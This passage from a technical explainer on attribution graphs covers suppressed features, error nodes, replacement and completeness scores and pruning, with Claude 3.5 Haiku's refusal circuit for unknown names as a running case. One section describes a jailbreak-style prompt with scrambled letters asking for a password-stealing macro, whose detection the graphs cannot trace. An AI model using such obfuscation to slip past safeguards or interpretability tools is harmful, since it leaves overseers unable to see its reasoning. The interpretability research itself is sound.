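Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over a large body of text. If feature *i* switches off feature *j* whenever *i* is active, the product $a_i a_j$ is always zero, so the filtered weight is zero too. The filter therefore discards the most effective inhibitors. Without the filter, a large negative weight between two features that never fire together could mean either that one suppresses the other or that their topics never occur together.

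### Known and unknown names

Suppressed features are central to how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides whether to answer a factual question. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave it an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, and asked which sport he plays. Haiku supplies "Pickleball" when it continues a text about him without the chat format, but as a chat assistant it apologizes and says it has no record of him.

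In the graph for the first word of the apology, sports features promote the names of sports, but a competing path through a group of "can't answer" features is stronger. The "can't answer" features get direct input from features that are active in any conversation between a human and the assistant, so they seem to be on by default. They also get input from "unknown name" features, which respond to the tokens of the name and to a general feature for first names.

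The researchers then asked the same question about Michael Jordan, which Haiku answers with "Basketball". An ordinary graph for that answer would leave out any inactive "can't answer" features. But the Batkin prompt had shown which features to look for, so the researchers could trace their inputs on the Jordan prompt. These features were all inactive or less active than on the Batkin prompt. They had negative edges from features for known answers and known entities, which received input from features related to Michael Jordan.

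Experiments on Haiku itself mostly supported this account. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" and "known entity" features on the Batkin prompt, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Inhibiting the "known answer" features on the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport. Activating the "unknown name" features on that prompt, however, was not enough to make the model refuse. The interventions also had to be quite strong compared with the features' normal activations, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism. The experiments show that these features can push the model in the expected direction, but they are weaker evidence that suppression at normal strength decides the answer.

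The same features help to explain an error. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", which he didn't write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Strongly inhibiting these "known answer" and "known entity" features made Haiku refuse. For Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who co-wrote the paper describing these experiments, none of the "known answer" features were active and Haiku declined to name a paper. Activating those features made it invent one. Familiarity with a name seems able to switch off the refusal even if the model doesn't know the answer.

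### Inputs that cancel and causes that are each sufficient

Suppression is easier to see when the target stays active, because the graph then has a negative edge. Lindsey and colleagues often found such edges in the late layers, from features that are active just before a certain token but make that token less likely. One of them lowers the logit for "Austin" in contexts where "Austin" is the likely next word, which counteracts the "say Austin" features. The researchers suspect that the suppressing features regulate the model's confidence, but aren't sure.

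In the running example, B's −1 and R1's +1 cancel at C. C's preactivation of 3 is the same as it would be if A were its only input, so the total gives no sign of either. The separate edges do, and both sources matter:

- Without B, C's activation rises to 4 and the logit to 4⅔.
- Without R1, C's preactivation falls to 2, which no longer exceeds the threshold. C switches off and the logit falls to 2, although R1's share of the logit through C was only ⅔.
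- Without both, nothing changes.

Grouping can hide this information. If a researcher grouped B and R1 and added up their edges, the group's edge to C would be zero. Ameisen and colleagues try to avoid this by choosing supernodes whose members affect later nodes in the same direction. *DifFRACT* adds up each feature's contributions over all image positions, which shrinks graphs of about 10,000 nodes roughly tenfold. The total stays exact, but a feature that raises the target at one position and lowers it at another can end up with almost no edge. Pruning doesn't have this particular problem, because its influence scores ignore the signs of edges.

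Redundancy, where each of several causes is enough on its own, creates a different problem. Suppose a simplified "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 2 and gets an input of 3 whenever the assistant speaks. Two features for a famous person each contribute −3, so the preactivation is −3 and the "can't answer" feature is off. Removing one suppressor raises the preactivation to 0, which is still below the threshold, so the output doesn't change. Removing both raises it to 3, and the model refuses.

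As in the two-input saturation example, no single number for each suppressor can match both the zero effect of removing it alone and its share of the effect of removing the suppressors together. The edges of −3 are exact for the preactivation, but a reader can see the redundancy only by comparing them with the threshold.

It isn't clear how common such strict redundancy is in real models, but Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths on almost every prompt they studied. For "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path promotes "basketball" through features related to Jordan and another promotes sports in general. Ameisen and colleagues found that removing either group of features had a large effect on the logit, so these paths are not simple backups for each other. They argue that a mechanism can be worth identifying even if the output doesn't strictly need it. They also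 note that initially inactive features may switch on after an intervention and dampen its effect. The graph has no node for this kind of backup.

### Finding the features that are missing

A researcher who already suspects that an inactive feature matters can add it as a target with one more backward pass. Without such a suspicion, it is hard to choose one from tens of millions. Ameisen and colleagues see this as a real loss, because the graphs' main attraction is that they let researchers explore without a hypothesis.

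They suggest a more automatic search, which would remove active features one at a time and record which inactive features switch on, meaning those "one ablation away" from being active. The search would find a feature with one decisive suppressor, but not the simplified "can't answer" feature above, which switches on only after two removals. Testing pairs quickly becomes impractical. A prompt of 20 tokens with 100 active features at each has 2,000 active features and about two million pairs.

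Comparing two prompts, as with Batkin and Jordan, narrows the search to features active on at least one of them. It can find a redundantly suppressed feature because the unknown name removes all the suppressors at once. Ameisen and colleagues expect this strategy to be key to many future analyses. It still requires guessing which contrast matters, and the two prompts may differ in other ways. Each prompt's graph also has its own frozen attention patterns and normalization denominators, so an edge can differ between the two graphs for reasons unrelated to the suppressed feature.

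*Circuit-Diff* (2026) keeps a factual prompt the same and uses an editing method called MEMIT to make the model answer it falsely. It then compares the graph for the true answer before the edit with the graph for the false answer after it. Standard graphs weight influence by the probabilities of several likely tokens. *Circuit-Diff* traces a single token with a weight of 1, so a feature's influence is its share of that token's attribution and is comparable between the two graphs. Keeping the prompt the same removes differences in wording, but an artificial edit may not work through the suppression that operates in the unedited model. MEMIT also changes MLP weights, so a transcoder trained on the unedited model may leave part of the difference in error nodes.

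### Averaging gradients along a path

An older approach tries to predict the effect of removing a feature more accurately, instead of looking for missing ones. Marks and colleagues took it in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), which built circuits from sparse autoencoder features and error terms before attribution graphs existed in their present form. For a single prompt *x* and a measure *m* of the model's output, they define a feature's indirect effect as the change in *m* when the feature's activation *a* is set to zero:

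$$\text{IE} = m(x \mid \text{do}(a = 0)) - m(x)$$

The "do" notation means that the researcher imposes the value. The method estimates this effect from gradients and keeps the features whose estimates pass a threshold. The cheaper estimate is attribution patching, which uses the gradient at the actual activation. As *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) notes, it needs only two forward passes and one backward pass for all components together. The more accurate one borrows from integrated gradients and averages over *N* activations between zero and *a*:

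$$\widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{grad}} = -a\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a}, \qquad \widehat{\text{IE}}_{\text{path}} = -a\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\alpha_k a}$$

where the fractions $\alpha_k$ run from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) describes the second estimate in its study of how models process sentences.

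Averaging gradients helps when a feature's effect saturates smoothly, but it can fail in a local replacement model with JumpReLU features. In the running example, removing A lowers the logit from 4 to 1, an effect of −3. The slope of the logit with respect to A is 1.5 when C is active and 0.5 when it is inactive. The single gradient gives −2 × 1.5 = −3, which happens to be right. As A goes from 0 to 2, C is inactive for two thirds of the path, so the average slope is about 0.83 and the estimate is −1.67. The missing 1.33 is the jump in the logit when C switches on, which the slopes don't include. Integrated gradients guarantees completeness only for continuous functions, and JumpReLU isn't continuous.

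This matters less for sparse feature circuits, because their gradients pass through the original model's layers, which have no such jumps. But each step of the average requires more passes through the model, and the original MLPs' derivatives make the connections between features depend on the prompt again. Redundancy also remains a problem. If the path changes one feature at a time, the average estimates the effect of removing that feature alone, so each of the two suppressors in the simplified example gets an estimate of zero and drops out of the circuit.

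## Error nodes and how much of the computation they carry

Error nodes in an attribution graph represent the parts of the computation that the transcoders failed to learn. Each is only a vector, with no label and no incoming edges. Suppressed features, by contrast, normally have no node in the graph.

The error node for layer $\ell$ and token position *c* holds the difference between what the original MLP wrote there and what the transcoders predicted:

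$$\epsilon^{\ell,c} = \text{MLP}^{\ell}\big(x_0^{\ell,c}\big) - \hat{y}^{\ell,c}$$

Here $x_0^{\ell,c}$ is the MLP's input on the given prompt, and $\hat{y}^{\ell,c}$ is the prediction. With a cross-layer transcoder, the prediction includes what features in earlier layers write to layer $\ell$.

The edges out of an error node are as exact as any others. A researcher can see the layer and token where something unexplained happened and how much it contributed to each later node, but not what it was or what caused it.

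### A constant that depends on the prompt

Error nodes resemble the relevance that biases and stabilizers absorb in older attribution methods, but the differences matter when reading a graph.

An error vector is constant only because the researcher froze it. Another prompt would give a different one, whereas a bias is the same on every input and so has no cause in the prompt. In the small graph from earlier, the token *e* contributes 2⅓ of the logit of 4, and the error nodes R1 and R2 contribute the other 1⅔. But *e* is the only token, so the original model must have computed R1 and R2 from *e* too, apart from any constants. The graph has no edges from *e* to the error nodes, so part of the prompt's effect can be attributed to them instead, much as it was to the bias for the saturating function.

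The relevance that a stabilizer absorbs disappears, whereas an error vector is part of the original MLP's output, and the graph records its location and effects. The amount absorbed and the size of the error both depend on the researcher's choices. A different stabilizer absorbs a different amount, and a better transcoder leaves a smaller error.

### The size of the errors

Ameisen and colleagues report that their largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalized reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, with an average of 235 active, and an error of 21.7%.

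These percentages probably understate how large the errors are in a graph, because edge weights are proportional to a vector's length, not its square. The training loss uses squared errors. If the reported percentages do too, the error vectors are about 34% as long as a typical MLP output in the 18-layer model (the square root of 0.115) and 47% as long in Haiku.

Such errors accumulate from layer to layer in the full replacement model, which matched the original model's top token on only half of the test prompts. The error terms in an attribution graph prevent this by correcting each layer's output before it reaches the next layer, but each correction adds to the computation that the error nodes carry.

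Open models have errors of similar size. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B explain about 70 to 80% of the variance in MLP outputs, which leaves 20 to 30% for the error nodes.

An average over layers can also hide which layers have the largest errors. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?*, Chatzoudis, Polyzos and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on the image models of CLIP, a system that matches images with text. On one of these models, their best CLT explained at least 96% of the variance in the first and last layers, but only about 86% in some layers in between. If language models follow the same pattern, errors would be largest in the middle of a graph, where Ameisen and colleagues tend to find the more abstract features.

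### Influence along all paths

Ameisen and colleagues measure how much a node matters for the answer by its influence, which counts every path from the node to the output. The size of the reconstruction error doesn't measure this, because a large error vector has no effect if no later node uses it, and a small one can determine the answer.

They begin with a matrix of edge weights, with a row for each target and a column for each source. They take absolute values and divide each row by its total, so that the shares of each target's input add up to 1. Call the result $\mathbf{A}$ (in bold, to distinguish it from feature A). Its entries are the strengths of single edges. The strength of a longer path is the product of its edges, and the matrix $\mathbf{A}^k$ contains the summed strengths of all paths with *k* edges. Total influence is then

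$$\mathbf{B} = \mathbf{A} + \mathbf{A}^2 + \mathbf{A}^3 + \cdots = (\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A})^{-1} - \mathbf{I}$$

The sum is finite because edges only lead forward through the model. If the longest path has *K* edges, every power of $\mathbf{A}$ above $\mathbf{A}^K$ is zero. Multiplying $\mathbf{I} + \mathbf{A} + \dots + \mathbf{A}^K$ by $\mathbf{I} - \mathbf{A}$ therefore leaves only $\mathbf{I}$, which gives the formula on the right. If a graph has several output nodes, their rows of $\mathbf{B}$ are averaged, weighted by the tokens' probabilities.

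In the small graph, C receives 3 from A, −1 from B and 1 from R1. The absolute values add up to 5, so the shares are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. The logit receives 2 from C, 1 from A and 1 from R2, so the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A and B receive all their input from *e*.

| Node | Paths to the logit | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| C | direct, 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A | direct, 0.25; through C, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 | 0.55 |
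| B | through C, 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R1 | through C, 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| R2 | direct, 0.25 | 0.25 |
| *e* | through A, 0.55; through B, 0.1 | 0.65 |

The influences of all the nodes add up to more than 1, because a path through both A and C counts toward the influence of each. But every path, traced back as far as possible, starts at the token embedding *e* or at one of the error nodes R1 and R2, so the influences of these three nodes add up to 1.

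### Replacement score and completeness score

The replacement score is the embeddings' share of this total, which is 0.65 in the example. The remaining 0.35 starts at error nodes.

The completeness score gives partial credit. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the fraction of each node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error nodes, averaged over nodes in proportion to their influence on the output. A and B have a fraction of 1, C has 0.8 and the logit has 0.75. Giving the logit itself a weight of 1, the score is

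$$\frac{0.55 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.75}{0.55 + 0.1 + 0.5 + 1} = \frac{1.8}{2.15} \approx 0.84$$

The result depends on which nodes the average includes. Embedding and error nodes have no incoming edges, and counting them in the average as fully explained would give 0.89.

A random walk makes the relation between the two scores clearer. Suppose someone starts at the logit and repeatedly steps back along an incoming edge, choosing each edge with a probability equal to its normalized weight, until they reach an embedding or an error node. A node's influence is the probability that the walk visits it, and the replacement score is the probability that the walk ends at an embedding. The denominator of 2.15 is the average number of steps. This leads to

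$$\text{completeness score} = 1 - \frac{1 - \text{replacement score}}{\text{average number of steps}}$$

In the example, this is 1 − 0.35/2.15, or 0.84 again. One minus the completeness score is therefore the average chance that a step ends at an error node. One minus the replacement score is the chance that the whole walk ends at one, which increases with the length of the walk if the chance per step stays the same.

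Attributions are complete in the older sense when they add up to the quantity they explain, but the completeness score doesn't measure this. The small graph is complete in that sense because the edges into C and those into the logit each add up exactly, yet its scores are 0.65 and 0.84. Even transcoders that returned zero on every input would give a complete graph, but it would explain only what the residual stream and attention heads carry straight from the embeddings to the logit.

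### What absolute values hide

Influence scores have to use absolute edge weights, because with signed weights a node's input shares could exceed 1 or require division by zero. As a result, the scores ignore cancellation. In an extreme case, a node receives 10 from one feature, −10 from another and 1 from an error node. The features cancel, so the node's net input of 1 equals the error node's contribution, but the scores attribute 20/21 of the input, or 95%, to features. If the two large contributions came from error nodes and the small one from a feature, 95% would count as unexplained even though the errors cancel.

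The effect is milder in the small graph. The signed contributions attribute 2⅓ of 4, or 58%, of the logit to *e*, compared with 65% for the replacement score. Ameisen and colleagues mention an alternative to taking absolute values, setting negative weights to zero, and this would give 62.5%. None of these figures is more correct in general, and a published replacement score is best read as the share of path weight in the graph that starts at known sources.

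An error can also be important despite having a low influence. R1 has an influence of only 0.1, but removing it switches C off and halves the logit.

### Published scores

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for an example prompt that reads like a line from a patent office letter, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". These are the scores for that one prompt, not averages:

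| Substitute for the MLPs | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million features | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Per-layer transcoders, 10 million features | 0.37 | 0.78 |

The completeness scores are almost equal but the replacement scores are far apart, perhaps because a random walk takes more steps in the second graph and so has more chances to reach an error node. About 20% of steps end at an error node in the first graph and 22% in the second, but the formula implies that the average walk takes about two steps in the first and almost three in the second. On a different prompt, an analogy about capitals, Ameisen and colleagues measured average path lengths of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders.

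On this prompt, most of the CLT's advantage seems to come from shorter paths rather than from explaining each node's input better. Shorter paths are easier to read, but a CLT would also score higher if it skipped steps that the original model takes.

Of the changes in method that Ameisen and colleagues tried, switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) brought the largest improvement, averaged over 260 prompts. Draye and colleagues report a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of about 0.95 with their CLTs for two open models, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Their graph for the prompt 'The opposite of "large" is' has a replacement score of 0.77.

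These numbers can't be ranked directly because the models and prompts differ. The number of active features also affects the scores. *Cross-Layer TopK* compares four ways of deciding which features may be active. Its own method allows 360 active features per token, distributed flexibly over the layers, and has a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902. Transcoders with JumpReLU features had the worst reconstruction error of the four but the second-best replacement score, which the paper attributes to their 452 active features per token.

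*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) builds graphs from the original MLP neurons and finds a replacement score of 1.0, the maximum, when all the neurons are included. Such a graph has no errors, but its nodes are the polysemantic units that transcoders were meant to replace. With only 10 to 100 active units, Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than a reduced set of neurons, while another set of transcoders, trained with a fixed number of active features, did not. Comparing replacement scores is therefore informative only when the graphs have similar numbers of active units and those units are about equally easy to interpret.

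The scores also don't measure how well researchers understand the features, since a feature with a wrong label still counts as explained. Ameisen and colleagues consider the gap between a feature's label and what it really represents another major source of error, because labels are usually much too coarse to account for exactly when a feature is active.

Neuronpedia uses the same names for scores with a stricter definition. According to *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), these scores give credit only to features that the user has grouped within a chosen part of the graph.

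### A refusal that starts at error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues describe a case where the errors hide everything of interest. They used a prompt with random capitals and scrambled letters in several words to ask Haiku for an Office macro that finds passwords and sends them out, and Haiku refused.

Features related to refusal are active at the start of Haiku's reply, but the graph doesn't show how the model recognized a harmful request in the scrambled text. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens are error nodes, so the trace stops there, even though the edges into the refusal features still add up exactly.

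Ameisen and colleagues don't find this surprising, because the prompt is unlike the CLT's training text. This is a serious limitation for studying jailbreaks, since people who write them often use unusual text on purpose.

No one knows how common such graphs are. Ameisen and colleagues found interesting mechanisms in their case studies despite the error nodes, but they chose those cases. In their joint review of the field, Lindsey and colleagues write that in many cases error nodes are "simply too prevalent" and prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

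### What the errors contain

If errors were random noise, they would be a nuisance but would hide no mechanism. Most of the evidence on whether they are random comes from sparse autoencoders. It may not fully apply to transcoders, because a sparse autoencoder reconstructs a state of the model, while a transcoder predicts the result of a computation.

In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024) tested how well a linear function of the model's activation vector could predict an autoencoder's error. It predicted about half of the error vector and over 90% of the variation in its length, so the errors are far from random. The unpredicted half seems to be different in kind, since it contains fewer features the autoencoder has yet to learn, and new autoencoders trained on it perform worse. It still accounts for a proportional share of the harm the errors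 do to the model's predictions.

Adding a "skip connection" to a transcoder might recover the predictable half of the error. This is a linear map from the MLP's input to its output, alongside the sparse features, and it should capture whatever part of the error is linear in the input. Lindsey and colleagues found that skip connections on GPT-2 reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement scores. They suspect this is because the linear map also passes on errors from earlier layers. The map's entire output counts toward reducing the reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from earlier features counts toward the replacement score. On Llama-3.2-1B, skip connections did give a net advantage, though a smaller one than CLTs.

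Predicting an error is easier than explaining it. A linear map can connect an error node to the vector before it, but if that vector is itself full of errors, the trace has only moved back one layer.

Experiments on sparse feature circuits, which combine autoencoder features with error terms, provide more direct evidence about what errors do. Marks and colleagues found that removing the errors in the residual stream does much more damage than removing those at the outputs of MLPs and attention layers. A preliminary follow-up on Gemma-2-2B used phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the next verb must agree with "girls". Removing the residual-stream errors destroyed the model's performance, and restoring a narrow group of features in the middle-to-late layers brought it back completely.

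One interpretation is that the errors contain intermediate results that the model needs to compute those later features, perhaps spread over several layers in a form that a single layer's autoencoder can't capture. But one of the important features in this part of the circuit represents a plural subject, and restoring features like it gives the model much of what it needs to choose the verb, whatever the errors contained. The experiment is therefore better evidence for where the errors act than for what they represent. Attempts to find logical combinations of simpler features in the errors were inconclusive.

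### Whether larger dictionaries remove the errors

Ameisen and colleagues attribute part of the problem to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model might represent. Their results partly support this. As they added features, reconstruction error fell and replacement and completeness scores rose, but with diminishing returns.

Engels and colleagues found that the contexts larger autoencoders reconstruct poorly are mostly the same as those for smaller ones. If this is also true of transcoders, a larger dictionary would further improve graphs of ordinary prompts but might do little for prompts like the scrambled request.

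Training the transcoders to reproduce the model's final output doesn't clearly solve the problem either. When Lindsey and colleagues tried this with per-layer transcoders on GPT-2, the KL divergence between the replacement model's predictions and the original model's fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the average reconstruction error barely changed. But the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. They note that a different balance between matching the output and reducing reconstruction error might work better.

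Larger dictionaries also tend to have more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features became less general as the CLT grew. A larger CLT moves part of the computation from error nodes to features, but researchers have more features to label and group by hand before the graph is readable.

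## Pruning thresholds and what the pruned graph no longer accounts for

Before researchers label and group parts of a raw attribution graph, a program removes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues report that their default settings typically reduce the number of nodes about 10-fold and the number of edges about 500-fold, depending on the prompt's length. The remaining edges keep their exact weights, but the weights of the edges entering a node may no longer add up to that node's input.

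### Pruning nodes, then edges

The program starts with the nodes:

1. Compute each node's influence, the summed strength of all its paths to the output.
2. Sort the nodes from most to least influential and keep a running total, as a share of the sum over all nodes.
3. Keep the nodes at the top of the list, up to a running total of 0.8.

The program then ranks the edges between the remaining nodes. An edge's score is its share of the target node's input (ignoring signs) multiplied by the target's influence, so a large edge into an unimportant node ranks low. If the target is an output node, the program uses its token's probability instead of its influence. The program keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score.

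Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds arbitrary and set them by hand to preserve the important paths in a graph small enough to read. They say that, "very roughly speaking," the thresholds correspond to a percentage of the total influence on the logits. One reason the match is only rough is that the nodes' influences add up to more than 1 (2.15 in the small graph), so keeping 80% of their sum isn't the same as explaining 80% of the logit.

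### The borderline node and the error nodes

The published pseudocode drops the node that takes the running total past the threshold but keeps the edge that does so. It also exempts no nodes from pruning, so embeddings, error nodes and even output nodes can be removed just as features can. This can't be intended for output nodes, because an output node has no path to the output, so its influence is zero and the program would delete it first. Any working version has to exempt at least the output nodes.

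The *circuit-tracer* library has the same defaults, 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges. Its documentation describes the node rule as "keep nodes with cumulative influence >= threshold". Taken literally, that rule would keep the least influential nodes. It presumably means the smallest set of top nodes whose total influence reaches the threshold, which would include the node that crosses it. The documentation doesn't mention whether embeddings or error nodes are exempt.

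*DifFRACT*, which traces circuits in image generators, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked nodes that covers at least 80% of the influence. It ranks input embeddings alongside features, so either can be pruned, but it always keeps error nodes. According to the paper, if error nodes were silently dropped, nobody could tell their absence from a real gap in the circuit.

### The small graph after pruning

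Sorted by influence, the nodes of the small graph have these running totals: *e* 0.30, A 0.56, C 0.79, R2 0.91, B 0.95 and R1 1.00. The pseudocode therefore keeps *e*, A and C. It removes the error nodes R1 and R2, along with B, the only feature that inhibits another. The edge-pruning step removes nothing more.

The table shows what is left under three versions of the rule:

| Rule at a threshold of 0.8 | Nodes kept, besides the logit | Visible input to C (actual: 3) | Visible input to the logit (actual: 4) |
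|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudocode (drop the borderline node) | *e*, A, C | 3 | 3 |
| Keep the borderline node | *e*, A, C, R2 | 3 | 4 |
| Keep the borderline node and all error nodes | *e*, A, C, R1, R2 | 4 | 4 |

In the first version, the logit's visible inputs are 2 from C and 1 from A, and the 1 from R2 is missing. C's visible input is still 3 because the two inputs that pruning removed, −1 from B and 1 from R1, cancel. But those two inputs made up two fifths of C's total input in absolute value, and C would switch off without R1.

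The second version is more misleading because every visible sum is correct, as in the full graph, so a reader can't tell from the numbers that two nodes are missing. In the third version, C's inputs add up to 4 instead of 3. It is the only one of the three in which a reader can tell from the sum that something negative is missing, even though the mismatch makes it look worse.

Removing an inhibitor also changes how much of the logit seems to come from the prompt. In the full graph, *e* adds 3 to the logit through A and subtracts ⅔ through B, so it contributes 2⅓ of the logit of 4. Without B, it seems to contribute 3.

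### Why pruned nodes count as errors

In the first version of the pruned graph, every remaining path starts at *e*. If a researcher calculated the replacement and completeness scores from this graph alone, both would be 1, the maximum. The full graph's scores were 0.65 and 0.84, so pruning would appear to have improved the explanation by deleting the unexplained parts.

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by counting pruned nodes as errors when they score a pruned graph. To a reader, a pruned feature resembles an error node, since it contributes to later nodes but the graph doesn't show where its own input came from. In the small graph, the route from *e* through B now counts as starting at an error, so the replacement score falls to 0.55. The completeness score falls to 0.78 because C now gets only 60% of its input from visible nodes.

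The scores that result from this rule show how much a stricter threshold costs. Ameisen and colleagues published four versions of the graph for one prompt, another made-up acronym:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Going from 27 to 55 nodes raises the score by 0.12. The next 82 nodes add 0.13, and the 99 after that add only 0.04. The default of 55 nodes therefore comes before the point where extra nodes stop helping much, and the main argument for it is that 55 nodes are easier to read than 137.

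At the default threshold, the 55-node graph leaves 30% of its nodes' inputs unexplained (weighted by influence), compared with 13% at a threshold of 0.95. More than half of the unexplained input in the default graph therefore comes from pruning rather than the transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues say they can generally cut the number of nodes tenfold while reducing completeness by only 20%, which is a good trade for exploring a graph. But a score for an unpruned graph is a poor measure of the smaller graph that people read.

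Pruning can also selectively remove error nodes. The random-walk formula implies that their combined share of all nodes' influence is one minus the completeness score. If an unpruned graph has a completeness score of 0.80, its error nodes account for 20% of the total influence, as much as the default threshold discards. This influence may be spread thinly, because there is one error node for every layer and position. If every error node ranked below the features, the pseudocode could remove them all and leave a graph that showed no errors.

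### From the pruned graph to the diagram

A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The diagrams in published case studies are much smaller because researchers select and group the features by hand.

Nobody has measured how much these diagrams explain. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score them, because the diagrams often omit parts of the graph that are necessary but "boring", such as features for "this is a math problem" in a graph about addition. Omitting such features is reasonable if the aim is to explain why the model answered 95 rather than 96, because they would be active in both cases. But without a score, a reader can't tell how much a diagram omits or whether everything omitted is boring. Grouping features into supernodes also makes the accounting inexact, because the edge between two groups is a weighted average over the target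 group's members.

One proposed way to simplify a graph on a more principled basis is to compare a family of prompts and set aside the features that are active on all of them. This would automatically remove the math-problem features, but it could also remove essential ones, such as the features that are active in any conversation with the assistant and drive Claude 3.5 Haiku's default refusal to answer.

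### Measuring the missing input directly

*DifFRACT* reports how far the visible edges fall short of a node's actual input, which replacement and completeness scores don't show. Its main model is FLUX.1[schnell], which creates an image in four denoising steps and processes image patches and prompt tokens in two parallel streams. Each graph explains the preactivation of one feature, at one position and one step. If $h_t$ is that preactivation and $b_t^{\text{eff}}$ is the effective bias (the part due to constants), the relative residual is

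$$\delta = \frac{\left|\sum_s A_{s\to t} - (h_t - b_t^{\text{eff}})\right|}{\left|h_t - b_t^{\text{eff}}\right|}$$

δ is zero when every source is included. In the small graph, after pruning with the pseudocode, δ is 25% for the logit and 0% for C.

*DifFRACT* gives δ for three image generators. The first column of percentages is for graphs before pruning, and medians are in parentheses:

| Model and type of target | Graphs | δ before pruning | δ after pruning | Median input to explain |
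|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 51 | 7.9% (6.5%) | 12.4% (10.9%) | 50.5 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], text features | 35 | 5.1% (4.2%) | 9.1% (8.3%) | 41.7 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image features | 80 | 25.1% (20.3%) | 27.7% (24.3%) | 11.8 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 80 | 60.6% (42.6%) | 62.3% (41.1%) | 1.8 |

The residual isn't zero even before pruning because the program leaves out every contribution smaller than 0.001. One image can have thousands of these, and together they matter. Rounding adds little, since δ changed by at most 0.35 percentage points when the researchers retraced four targets at higher numerical precision.

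Pruning itself adds about 4 percentage points on FLUX.1[schnell] and about 2 on the other models. This pruning is mild, though, since it removes only a little over half of the nodes and keeps all error nodes. It runs after an earlier step has merged each feature's copies at different positions.

*DifFRACT* attributes the large percentage residuals for SD3.5-medium mostly to a small denominator. Features in that model are about ten times weaker than in the FLUX models, and in 45 of the 80 graphs the input to explain is below 2, so missing even less than one unit leaves a large percentage unexplained. The effect is clearer in FLUX.1[dev], whose graphs miss about the same absolute amount as those for FLUX.1[schnell] (a median of 2.55 compared with 3.10), but from a total about a quarter as large.

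This explanation accounts for only part of the difference. In the 35 SD3.5-medium graphs with a larger input to explain, the median residual before pruning is still 26.5%, about four times the figure for image features in FLUX.1[schnell]. The program also applied the same 0.001 cutoff to features that are ten times weaker, which may have discarded a larger share of their input. The missing part can matter even when the denominator is small. If a feature's inputs add up to only 1.8, an unexplained 0.8 could determine whether it is active.

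For SD3.5-medium, the median residual fell slightly after pruning. *DifFRACT* notes that pruning sometimes reduces δ on individual targets, when the edges it removes happen to offset an earlier error, and warns against reading this as a better explanation. As with C in the small graph, the cause is that δ uses signed sums, so missing inputs that cancel do not affect it.

Even when the residual is low, features may explain only part of the input. After pruning, image features in FLUX.1[schnell] get on average 46% of their input from other features, 30% from error nodes and 12% from the embeddings, with another 7.5% lost to the cutoffs and 4.4% to pruning. *DifFRACT* concludes that such a graph accounts for roughly half of its target. For text features, other features supply 84% of the input and error nodes only 3.5%.

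### Residuals compared with the effects of removing features

*DifFRACT* also compares its graphs with experiments on the original models. For each graph, the researchers took the 30 feature nodes with the most influence on other features. They removed these one at a time from the original model and measured how much the preactivations of the other 29 changed, which gives 870 pairs per graph. They then ranked the pairs once by measured change and once by influence in the graph, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 if they are identical.

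| Model and type of target | Median δ before pruning | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1[schnell], image features | 6.5% | 0.69 |
| FLUX.1[schnell], text features | 4.2% | 0.56 |
| FLUX.1[dev], image features | 20.3% | 0.64 |
| SD3.5-medium, image features | 42.6% | 0.57 |

The text features have both the lowest residual and the lowest correlation. SD3.5-medium has ten times their residual but almost the same correlation. So across these four groups, the share of a feature's input that the edges account for is a poor predictor of how well the graph ranks the effects of removing features. This may be partly because the correlation covers only the most influential features, whereas the residual includes everything the cutoffs discard.

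The correlations support using influence to rank nodes, but they don't test pruning. They come from unpruned graphs and cover only nodes that pruning would be unlikely to remove. The correlations also ignore signs, so they would be just as high if the graph showed inhibition as excitation.

### Limits on which nodes the program explores

For long prompts, some of the graph can be missing before pruning starts, because running a backward pass for every active feature would take too much computation.

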